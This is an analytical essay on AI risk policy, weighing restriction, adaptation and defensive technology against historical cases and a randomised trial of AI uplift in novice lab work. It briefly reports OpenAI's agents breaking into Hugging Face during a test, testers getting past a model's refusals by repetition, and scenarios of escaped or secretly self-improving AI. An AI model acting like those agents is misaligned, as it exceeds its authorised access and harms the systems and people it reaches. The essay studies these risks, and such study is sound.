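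They also think restriction would be hard to enforce. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and the cost keeps falling, so inspectors would need ever more intrusive powers over ever smaller data centres. If a few models ran most applications, an attacker who found one flaw could use it everywhere, as the makers of computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A society that had relied on restriction would be badly prepared if someone leaked or stole a model.

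Developers also can't rely on training models to refuse harmful requests, because harmful and harmless requests often look the same. A request for a persuasive email, for example, could be for marketing or fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into email filters, secure browsers and staff training, which work whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor admit that some of the measures they favour, such as releasing models openly, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would pursue those measures cautiously and prepare to change course. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission for anyone worried about coups by automated armies.

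### When there may be no second attempt

Even if all this is true of hospitals and factories, it may miss the main danger. Todd writes in *What would actually reduce AI risk* that people can lose control of a sufficiently powerful autonomous AI only once. Resilience involves learning from failures, and people can't learn from a failure they don't survive.

Todd also expects that AI could start to speed up AI research, with each better system helping to build the next. He thinks this *intelligence explosion* might take 3 to 12 months by default. It could happen inside a single company, even if no hospital or factory adopted the new systems. Todd adds that the leading companies aren't required to tell the government what their systems can do, so one could start an intelligence explosion in secret.

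Timing matters even if society adapts well. Suppose, for illustration, that a new kind of AI brings a 5% chance of irreversible disaster in its first year, and each year of experience halves the yearly risk. The total risk is a little under 10%, and about half of it falls in the first year, before anyone has learned from experience with the system. If people could do a year's worth of learning before the system arrived, the total would fall to about 5%.

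Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds even if AI research speeds up enormously, because they expect harm to come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, counts against that expectation, since OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test. Still, Hugging Face was resilient enough to keep operating.

They also call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, meaning that further research could show that the true risk is zero. Astronomers once gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the question. The comparison is useful but limited, because the astronomers had years to take their measurements.

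The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops attended by over 300 people, compares the "normal technology" view with one in which AI becomes an autonomous power, but doesn't choose between them. It recommends that officials ask what evidence would support or challenge a claimed risk, and whether that evidence would arrive before the outcome could no longer be changed. Evidence of gradual job losses would probably arrive in time, but evidence of a secret intelligence explosion might not, which is a good reason to require companies to report what their systems can do.

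### Adapting to AI that has already spread

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe what resilience would involve in practice. They divide the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm has a wider impact. At the first two stages, people can change the AI or limit who gets it. *Adaptation* means acting at the last three, taking the AI and its spread as given.

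In one of their examples, a criminal uses AI to send *spear-phishing* emails, deceptive messages tailored to particular people. The targets work for an arms manufacturer. The initial harm is that the criminal gets into the company's files, and the wider impact is that a foreign state buys the designs and builds the weapon. There are three kinds of adaptation:

- *Avoidance* makes the attempt harder or less attractive. The company could hide its employees' names and contact details, and governments could make punishment more certain.
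- *Defence* makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The company could train staff to recognise such emails, and let only a few people open sensitive files, with a colleague's approval.
- *Remedy* limits the damage afterwards. The company could keep false documents among the real ones. The government could give engineers reasons not to work for the foreign state, which may need their unwritten know-how to use the designs.

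All these measures leave people free to use AI, so they avoid much of the conflict over who should have it. Most are still targeted, because Bernardi and colleagues start from a threat model.

Adaptation also becomes more necessary as AI gets cheaper. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Bernardi and colleagues still see a role for restriction but conclude that governments can't rely on it alone. They recommend *staged release*, in which a company gradually widens access to a system so that others have time to prepare.

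A companion essay, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, gives cars as a precedent. Thanks to seat belts, airbags, enforced speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving, road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. But deaths had risen for decades before that, and society could survive learning so slowly because no single crash could kill everyone.

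The framework fits loss of control less well. Bernardi and colleagues consider a future in which companies, governments and armies leave important decisions to AI. They propose that government agencies remove harmful AI decision-makers from their roles, but by then officials may have lost the power and independent judgment this requires.

### Defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed in 2023 that people speed up the technologies that help defenders more than attackers. He called this approach "d/acc", where the "d" stands for defensive, among other things. Bernardi and colleagues cite him when they recommend that governments encourage AI companies to build systems for defence. The approach appeals because it makes people safer without anyone having to decide who may own AI.

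For example, to protect against pandemics, Todd wants health agencies to look for unknown viruses by sequencing the genetic material in wastewater, governments to stockpile protective equipment, and building owners to clean the air with filters and ultraviolet light. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others, and protective equipment and cleaner air each cut transmission by 45%. Each infected person then infects about 0.9 others, and the outbreak shrinks. Protective equipment and cleaner air work even if nobody knows who made the virus or whether AI helped.

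AI has already helped defenders find flaws in software. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months. Mozilla had been given access to Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. In Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), the developers credit more capable models and their own better methods of directing the models and filtering the results.

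But a fix protects people only once they have installed it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment with the Chinese model GLM-5.3. Researchers used it to turn Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Attackers can see from a published fix where the flaw was, so finding more bugs can also give them more openings until the updates arrive. Even then, people may not install them. One reader who commented on Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) realised only from the post that he hadn't updated the browser on his phone.

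Attackers probably keep the advantage wherever repairs are slow. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, says a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, while a hospital can't. This reverses part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because slow diffusion can hold back defenders more than attackers. Testing and regulation slow the spread of AI in hospitals, but criminals skip both. The problem may be worse in biology, because people can't download protection against a new virus.

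Defensive technology also depends on some restriction on access. Mozilla had a head start because it got Mythos before most attackers could get anything similar. If the most capable models go to defenders first, someone has to choose the defenders. The maker of a browser with hundreds of millions of users is an obvious choice, but a small clinic or a dissident newspaper could easily be left out.

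### The case of open-weight models

The dispute is sharpest over *open-weight* models, whose parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes both sides in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Users can run such a model on their own computers without sending data to its maker, adapt it to their needs, and keep it even if the maker later withdraws it. Researchers can study it more closely. It can also be much cheaper: AISI estimated that a long test of hacking ability cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. The Next Web reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July break-in.

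Open models do less for ordinary people's bargaining power than these benefits suggest. They stop a few AI companies from dictating terms to everyone else, but they don't make workers more necessary. An employer can replace staff with a downloaded model as easily as with a rented one, and more cheaply. People worried about the intelligence curse therefore have a reason to support open models, but shouldn't expect them to solve it.

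The people most at risk are those who can't improve their defences quickly. Users can remove an open model's safeguards and run it where nobody can monitor them, and the developer can't recall the copies. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by repeating the request. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* mentions one harm that is already occurring, in which high-school pupils use open AI systems to make humiliating fake images of women and girls.

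How much time does a company buy by keeping its best model closed? Epoch AI and AISI both estimated how long open-weight models take to match the abilities of closed ones:

| Who measured, and when | Ability | How far open models lagged |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | About 4 months |
| AISI, during 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
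| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

For its July estimate, AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks and on simulated computer networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model from November 2025. The networks had no active defenders, so these results don't show that the model could break into a well-guarded company.

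*How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as wide as the public tests show. CAISI, a US government testing centre, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

These lags show how much time one company gains by withholding a model while other developers keep releasing theirs. A worldwide ban on open release might gain much more time, but nobody has measured that. An American ban would probably gain little, because Chinese companies make GLM and DeepSeek. Developers who release open models can also give defenders a head start. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the Chinese company Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while security partners evaluated the model.

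The next few months matter more than usual because AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If the July lag applied to those models, open models would match them between August and November, although AISI warns that its results don't predict this. Four months is a long time for Mozilla, but a hospital that needs a year to replace vulnerable equipment would still be exposed for five to eight months after open models caught up. Restriction is therefore worth much more if someone uses the delay to help the slowest defenders.

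### A safer but worse future

Restriction could also be a mistake even if it succeeds. MacAskill and Assadi, in *Against Maxipok*, imagine that terrorists might use advanced bioweapons to wipe out humanity. In their example, a strong world government could reduce the extinction risk from 1% to zero, but it would lock in authoritarian control and make the whole future 5% less valuable.

Without the world government, the future is worth 100 if humanity survives, but a 1% risk of extinction lowers its expected value to 99. With the world government, survival is certain but the future is worth only 95. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Maxipok* principle favours the world government, because it says to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and a 5% loss is too small to count as one. MacAskill and Assadi reject the principle because it favours the option with the lower expected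 value. On their figures, the world government would be worth having only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%.

The argument holds only if the damage lasts, and past dictatorships have fallen. MacAskill and Assadi answer that AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because people could copy the enforcing system, store backups, and check each version against the original. A dictator might need to stay in power for only ten years if he used them to find a way to stay for twenty more, and advanced AI arrived before those twenty years ended.

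A defender of Maxipok might instead argue that futures are close to all-or-nothing. Perhaps any society competent enough to survive would eventually work out what is best and pursue it, so a permanent 5% loss would be unlikely. MacAskill and Assadi see no guarantee that an immortal dictator would learn what is good or care about it. They also expect different groups to control different resources and use some better than others, which allows for many outcomes between the best and the worst.

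Their example favours the world government by assuming that centralisation makes humanity safe. But Todd points out that a single leading AI project has no backup if it goes wrong. If the world government had a 2% chance of falling to a ruler who permanently ruined humanity's prospects, it would raise existential risk from 1% to 2%, and a follower of Maxipok should oppose it too.

A commenter on *Against Maxipok* objected that nobody knows how to reduce AI risk, since people can't agree whether to slow development or press on. If anything, this is a reason to prefer measures that people can reverse, and it doesn't justify a world government.

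### Measures acceptable under both approaches

Narayanan and Kapoor list policies that would help however AI develops, including incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and transparency rules for developers. Todd expects much faster change, but he also wants better whistleblower protection and independent tests of the latest models. These measures let outsiders see what AI companies are doing without spreading dangerous systems or putting one authority in charge of them.

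Agreeing on who should hold the most capable AI is harder. Todd opposes releasing everything openly because this would eventually give anyone the means to create advanced bioweapons. He also opposes a single project because it could gain too much power. He wants models that no one person can command and that are tested for hidden loyalties. He would also like countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to be able to check American models themselves. These measures would limit the power of any one developer without giving every user the same capabilities, but people would still have to trust a fairly small group.

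Restrictions with an end date are another possible compromise. *Converging Risks* recommends delaying and restricting broad access to capabilities that favour attackers, while strengthening defence. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that major treaties should need reauthorisation. A legislature could combine these ideas by restricting a hacking capability for six months, giving hospitals and software makers early access, and letting the rule lapse unless legislators voted to renew it. Renewal could become routine, but tying it to evidence, such as the share of hospitals that had repaired the known flaws, would make that less likely.

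Some emergency measures are harder to make acceptable because they could be abused. Todd says engineers could design chips that let people track and switch off the computers an escaped AI was using. But whoever controlled the switch could also use it against a rival company or a political opponent. Requiring several independent bodies to approve its use would make abuse harder, but it would also slow the response to an AI that might be copying itself quickly.

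## What history shows

The case for keeping people useful to those in power depends on the historical claim that rulers treat people well when they need them. Oil states, the model for Drago and Laine's "intelligence curse," are a natural test because their governments depend less on taxpayers.

### Oil and democracy

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10, then tested whether its fuel exports, as a share of the economy, predicted its score five years later. He controlled for income, religion, OECD membership and earlier score. Fuel exports one standard deviation higher (a typical gap between countries) predicted a democracy score 0.49 points lower. For a state as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995, the estimated loss was 1.5 points.

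Exports of food and other crops had no such effect. Farming employs many people and gives governments little easy revenue, so the contrast fits the idea that a government's need for workers matters. Ross suggested three ways oil could weaken democracy: rulers could keep taxes low and buy support, they could pay for larger security forces, and the economy could grow without producing the educated, specialised workers who are hardest to coerce.

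He reported in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he compared each country only with its own past. Oil states might therefore be undemocratic for some other lasting reason, such as their history or their neighbours. Haber and Menaldo (2011) pursued this possibility with data going back to 1800. Among 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, they found eight where democracy seemed to fall as resource income rose, 19 where it seemed to rise, and 26 with no clear pattern. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

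Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and objected that Haber and Menaldo had no control group. Oil states did become somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil became much more so. The two-century span of the data also obscured a change in the 1970s. Until then, a few foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or renegotiated contracts, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries did so more than twice as often as oil producers.

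The size of the effect is harder to establish. When Andersen and Ross dated the change to 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person was associated with a loss of 1 point over five years on a 100-point democracy scale. When they dated it to 1984, the loss was 4.7 points. The estimate is too sensitive to the chosen date to use for forecasting. Even so, the timing suggests that oil does most damage to democracy when the government itself collects the money. This is a problem for proposals to have the state rely on taxes from AI companies and share out the proceeds, because that state would be in much the same position as the oil states after 1980.

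Some governments have also had to rely on their people again. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examines 36 countries whose oil production peaked and then fell for at least a decade. Fifteen years after the peak, their democracy scores were about 9 points higher on a 100-point scale than the trend among oil producers would predict. The difference was about 13 points for countries whose production peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell, protests for democracy became more common, and elections became more competitive. Other events around the time of the peaks may have contributed, though, and these countries remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

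Reviews of the literature mostly support Ross. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found a nontrivial negative association between oil and democracy that varied by region and institutions. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, concluded that oil helps dictatorships last, but that studies disagree on whether it weakens existing democracies. The best-supported finding therefore explains why dictators stay in power, which is less relevant to citizens of a democracy that adopts AI than how democracies fail.

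Some serious researchers disagree. Brückner, Ciccone and Tesei found in *Oil Price Shocks, Income, and Democracy* that rising oil prices made countries more democratic. Each extra percentage point of growth from higher prices raised democracy scores by around 0.2 percentage points at once and 2 in the long run. Smith and Waldner (2021) argue that researchers have mistaken a set of chance events in the Middle East and North Africa for a global pattern.

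The evidence that resources make countries poorer is weaker still. In *Natural Resources and Economic Growth*, Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov (2015) reviewed 402 estimates from 33 studies and found little overall support for a curse on growth. However, Dauvin and Guerreiro (2016) found a "soft curse" in developing countries in *The Paradox of Plenty*. A country can apparently get richer from oil while its people gain little say in how it is run.

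### Norway, Oman and Qatar

Norway is the standard exception. It found its oil in 1969, more than half a century after women and men there had won the vote. Ross saw no harm to democracy from large oil discoveries in Norway, Britain or the United States, which is roughly what his model predicts for rich countries. He estimated that a country of 20 million people that started to export $10 billion of oil a year would lose 0.93 points on the democracy scale he used if its average income were $800, but only 0.16 points if it were $8,000.

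Norway also puts its oil revenue into a public fund and aims to spend only about the expected return, so its politicians still depend on ordinary taxes. *Natural Resources* (van der Ploeg, 2011) pairs Norway with Botswana, which has mined diamonds and held regular elections since soon after independence in 1966. A country evidently doesn't have to start out rich to avoid the curse. But in both countries, people still did nearly all the work and staffed the army and police. Norway and Botswana are therefore stronger evidence that a democracy can survive a windfall than that it could survive no longer needing people for these roles.

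Dictatorships with similar amounts of oil money also treat people very differently. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each had a little over $8,000 of resource income per person between 1995 and 2014 and a single ruler from the 1970s onwards. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor.

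Eibl and Hertog attribute generosity like Oman's to the threat of revolution. Sultan Qaboos took power during a rebellion and used welfare to win people over. He had reason to fear the rebels even though he didn't need their labour. People can therefore have leverage without doing profitable work, which makes the historical claim broader than Drago and Laine's version. This is little reassurance about AI, however, because a ruler with automated police would have less to fear from a rebellion.

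Qatar is a harder case for the claim. Citizens make up only about a tenth of the population, and foreigners do almost all the private-sector work. The state needs the foreigners' labour far more than its citizens', yet it gives the citizens free schooling, health care and secure public jobs. For years, many foreign workers couldn't change jobs or leave the country without their employer's permission. Employers needed workers, but they could replace any one of them with someone else from abroad. People who worry about AI should therefore consider how easily employers can replace workers, as well as how many people still have jobs.

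### How people won the vote

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that rich elites gave the vote to people who might use it to tax them because they feared revolution and couldn't otherwise make a believable promise. The poor can threaten revolt only occasionally, perhaps after a bad harvest or a lost war. At such a moment the elite can offer cheap bread or lower taxes, but everyone knows it may withdraw them once the danger passes, whereas the vote is much harder to take back.

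Suppose, for example, that a revolution would be worth 100 to the poor (all numbers here are invented). They discount the future at 10% a year, so an income of 1 every year, starting next year, is worth 10 to them today. In a dangerous year, the elite can hand over 30. If one future year in ten is dangerous, the poor can expect an average of 3 a year after this one. The offer is worth 30 + 30 = 60, less than a revolution, so they revolt. If the vote would bring them 12 every year, starting now, it is worth 12 + 120 = 132, more than a revolution. The elite does better to extend the vote than to face a revolution.

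If half of all years were dangerous, the poor could expect 15 a year on average, and the offer of bread would be worth 30 + 150 = 180. They would accept it and remain without the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this reasoning to explain why Germany, with its powerful socialist movement, got a welfare state well before full democracy. People with steady bargaining power may get good treatment without lasting rights. The vote is unusual in that it can protect people after they lose their bargaining power. On this account, anyone who expects AI to weaken workers should try to secure lasting rights early, which counts against Davidson's suggestion that work on gradual disempowerment can wait.

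Britain's Reform Act of 1832 fits the theory quite well. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced it, said the principle of his reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The Act raised the electorate from about 490,000 to about 800,000, which still left out most men and all women. Aidt and Franck (2015) tested the theory using the Swing riots of 1830–31, in which farm labourers smashed the threshing machines that were taking their winter work. Places more exposed to the riots elected more supporters of reform in 1831. Aidt and Jensen (2014) similarly found that European governments between 1820 and 1938 were more likely to extend the vote after revolutions in other countries.

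Rival explanations fit other reforms better. Lizzeri and Persico (2004) argue that many members of the British elite wanted a larger electorate because it would encourage politicians to offer public goods, such as the clean water that growing cities badly needed, instead of favours to a few people. Competition between parties also mattered, as in 1867, when Disraeli's Conservatives passed a bigger reform than the Liberals had proposed the year before. In New Zealand, women won the vote in 1893 after a campaign of mass petitions, with no threat of revolution.

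These explanations can all be partly right, but they have different implications for a society with little human work. Ordinary people can threaten revolution only if they are able to defeat or disrupt the state, and AI could remove that ability. A party that needs votes to beat another party has a reason to court people whether or not they have jobs. That reason lasts as long as elections are free, so protecting elections may be more valuable than protecting employment.

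### Armies and rival states

States have also needed people to fight. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014), a study of 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000, found that railways let states move and feed huge armies in the nineteenth century, and that precise long-range weapons later made such armies less useful. The era of the mass army overlapped with large gains for ordinary people. In 1918, after four years of world war, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30, and the electorate grew from about 8 million to 21 million.

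Taxes changed in a similar way. Scheve and Stasavage found that countries that raised mass armies in the First World War increased taxes on the rich far more than countries that didn't. In the United States, the top income tax rate rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. Scheve and Stasavage attribute these increases to a demand for fairness, because poorer families were sending their sons to fight while some of the rich made money from the war.

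But military service didn't always bring rights. Black Americans fought in both world wars, yet many Southern states kept most of their Black residents from voting until the 1960s. The Soviet Union raised one of the largest armies in history and held no free elections. Soldiers seem to have gained the most rights where they could already organise or where politicians were competing for their support.

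The period after mass armies shrank is more encouraging. Britain stopped conscripting men in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from people it no longer needed as soldiers. Top tax rates did fall, which Scheve and Stasavage link partly to the end of mass warfare. So a right can outlast the need that helped create it, though a policy that politicians can change in any budget is less secure. But both governments still needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers, so the end of conscription removed only one of several reasons to look after them.

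*Anarchy as Architect* (MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2024) is the source of the bronze and iron example that Drago and Laine borrowed. Once plentiful iron had replaced scarce bronze, states that armed many people could beat states that armed few, and economic inequality fell. On this view, power spread because arming more people won battles, not because rulers' values changed.

The argument's mechanism is plausible, but the historical evidence for it is weak because changes this large are rare and other things changed at the same time. Assyria equipped large armies with iron and remained a harsh monarchy, so widely available weapons didn't guarantee a share of power. *War Interaction Capacity and the Structures of State Systems* also questions the usual view that foreign competition makes rulers take more from their people, arguing that rulers take as much as they can at any level of competition.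 If that's right, a treaty that reduced rivalry over AI might do less for ordinary people than MacInnes and colleagues' account implies.

Rivalry seems to speed up states' adoption of new technology. According to *Technological Change and the International System*, countries over the past two hundred years adopted technologies faster when power was spread among more states, because leaders feared falling behind. Some people want several countries to have advanced AI so that none can dominate, but that balance of power might also speed up the replacement of workers in all of them.

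### The ozone layer

Targeted action has had at least one great success. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in fridges and spray cans. CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them up and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. Without the ozone layer, far more ultraviolet light would reach the ground, causing cancers and damaging crops. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty that governments agreed in 1987, restricted the production and use of the gases. It originally required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into a phase-out.

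Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated continued growth in the use of ozone-depleting gases and found that the world would have lost two-thirds of its ozone by 2065. The actual ozone layer is expected to return to its 1980 condition over most of the world by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066, according to a 2022 United Nations assessment.

The treaty worked even though scientists had been wrong about important parts of the danger. They had expected gradual thinning around the world, but in 1985 British researchers reported a deep seasonal hole over Antarctica that no model had predicted. Cutting CFCs was still the right response, because the gases caused both the expected damage and the hole. A measure that protected people only from the predicted effects might have failed.

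The treaty also relied on conditions that its negotiators hadn't created. Scientists were free to publish bad news about a profitable product, and governments believed them. A few chemical companies made most of the gases and could develop substitutes. Limits on trade with countries outside the treaty gave governments a reason to join, and richer countries paid into a fund to help poorer ones comply. Independent monitoring mattered long afterwards. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China, after which emissions fell again.

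Even this success had a side effect. Many companies switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but trap a lot of heat, so governments amended the treaty in 2016 to reduce their use too.

### The spread of nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are a more mixed case. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either usually takes large, expensive plants. Efforts to stop these weapons from spreading concentrate on that step. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let international inspectors check that nobody diverts material from civilian reactors. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament.

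In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. By 2025 only nine did. This doesn't prove that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty worked, since many countries may never have wanted a bomb, and countries that didn't want one were the most willing to sign. Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) tried to account for this and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

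Governments determined to build nuclear weapons found ways around the restrictions. India's 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and supplier countries then coordinated their export rules. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, and inspectors got wider powers after the discovery. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a weapon three years later. The record supports blocking specific pathways, if the people doing it expect their first safeguards to fail and keep repairing them.

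Nuclear inspections also depended on favourable political and economic conditions. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, but neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. American military protection gave allies such as West Germany less need for their own, and American pressure helped to stop programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. Solingen (2007), in *Nuclear Logics*, argues that governments whose political survival depended on foreign trade and investment had more to lose from building weapons. If alliances or trade broke down, more countries might leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty even if inspections remained just as thorough.

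Inspectors also have something physical to inspect. They can count fuel rods and look for traces of enriched uranium, while monitoring stations can detect CFCs in the air. No inspector could count the copies of a published AI model, so the nearest equivalent is the supply of advanced computer chips, which few companies can make.

### Guessing at the future from 1500

Molina and Rowland found a danger that was already building up, so they could study its causes. Planning for dangers centuries ahead is a different problem. Several writers have argued that people who tried it in the past would have done more good by making broad improvements, and three versions of this argument appear on the EA Forum.

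Beckstead imagines someone in 1500 who reads a story about a device like the telephone and wants future people to communicate as well as possible. Drafting telephone designs would be useless, because the person knows nothing about electricity. Teaching, or defending science against its political and religious enemies, would help later generations invent the telephone. Brian Tomasik, an essayist on reducing suffering, imagines an altruist in 1800, before most of modern economics, physics and biology was developed. This person would almost certainly choose the wrong specific issue, but might correctly guess that peace, wisdom and cooperative institutions mattered. The writer Gwern Branwen imagines someone in England in 1500 who spends a lifetime studying the Devil and the Apocalypse to prevent the end of humanity. This person would have contributed more through ordinary work, investment or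 scientific discovery.

These examples make the argument look more one-sided than it is. An altruist in 1800 had an excellent targeted option in smallpox vaccination, which Edward Jenner had described in print two years earlier. Vaccination eventually eradicated the disease, which killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century alone. Broad aims can also be mistaken. Many people in England in 1500 would have considered spreading their faith the best possible improvement, and would have backed it over science. The economic growth that Gwern recommends also paid for nuclear weapons and CFCs. The examples look convincing partly because modern readers already know which broad improvements turned out well.

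Toby Ord replies that the comparison with earlier centuries is misleading. Most existential risk now comes from human activity, and from technologies developed only since about the mid-twentieth century. Someone in 1500 had no nuclear arsenals to reduce or laboratories to make safer. People today can often identify the technology, the organisations that control it and the steps that might lead to disaster, so targeted work should achieve far more than it would have in the past.

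Ord is right that today's planners know more, but people don't always recognise a danger they have created. Chemists developed CFCs in the late 1920s as a safer refrigerant than the poisonous or flammable gases then in use. More than forty years passed before anyone saw the threat to the ozone layer. A careful planner in 1935 could have listed every known hazard of refrigeration and treated CFCs as the solution. Once Molina and Rowland had described how CFCs could damage the ozone layer, governments took only 13 years to agree a treaty.

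Much of the disagreement is about how far ahead people are planning. Tomasik doubted that anyone could pick the right specific issue "more than a few decades out", which leaves room for targeted work on dangers that might arrive sooner. Beckstead's reader could leave the telephone to later generations because nothing terrible would happen if they took another century. That reasoning fails for any danger that could strike before better-informed people can deal with it. Ord has the better argument for AI systems that already exist or that companies expect to build within a few years, but today's planners may be almost as badly placed as the student of the Devil to address dangers from whatever follows those systems.

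### Missing cases

Rulers have sometimes come to need some groups less than before, but no state has ever run without human workers. Researchers therefore can't safely extend a trend from Norway and Saudi Arabia to a fully automated state. The effect of rulers needing people less might grow steadily as AI takes over more work, or it might stay small until rulers can replace their soldiers and then become very large.

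The surviving cases may also be misleading. Waldner and Smith (2020), in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, point out that a study of every existing country still leaves out the ones that disappeared. Their example is the Arabian Peninsula. Suppose oil helped some small monarchies stay independent, while stronger neighbours absorbed similar monarchies without oil. A modern dataset would include the oil-rich monarchies and omit the others. Oil would then seem to explain why the monarchs stayed in power, even if it had only kept their countries independent.

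Survival is also weak evidence that a danger was small. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and 77 years have passed without a nuclear war between states that both had the bomb. If the risk of such a war had been 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for that long would have been about 46%. At 2% a year, it would have been about 21%. The absence of war is consistent with either rate, so it can't show how much was due to treaties, cautious leaders or luck. The problem is worse with extinction, because any historian will find that humanity has survived so far, however likely it was to die out.

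## What controlled experiments show

Researchers have run randomised trials on a few steps towards catastrophe and on a few of the social conditions that might prevent one. In these trials they assign a treatment at random, so any large difference between the groups afterwards probably comes from the treatment. Historians can't test how much oil mattered to the twentieth century this way, because they can't rerun the century without it.

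### Novices in a laboratory

Much of the worry about engineered pandemics rests on the assumption that AI can help an unskilled person do skilled laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested this over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants were 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous biology questions switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI.

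Participants worked alone on tasks modelled on building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions. The main measure was how many people finished three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Four people with AI finished all three (5.2%), compared with five without AI (6.6%).

Experts had predicted 27% and skilled forecasters 12%. Because there were only nine successes, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters to multiplying them by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial of this size would have only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

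Measures of partial progress were more favorable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model, which gave an estimated 1.4-fold *uplift* (the improvement in a person's chance of success compared with other tools) on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

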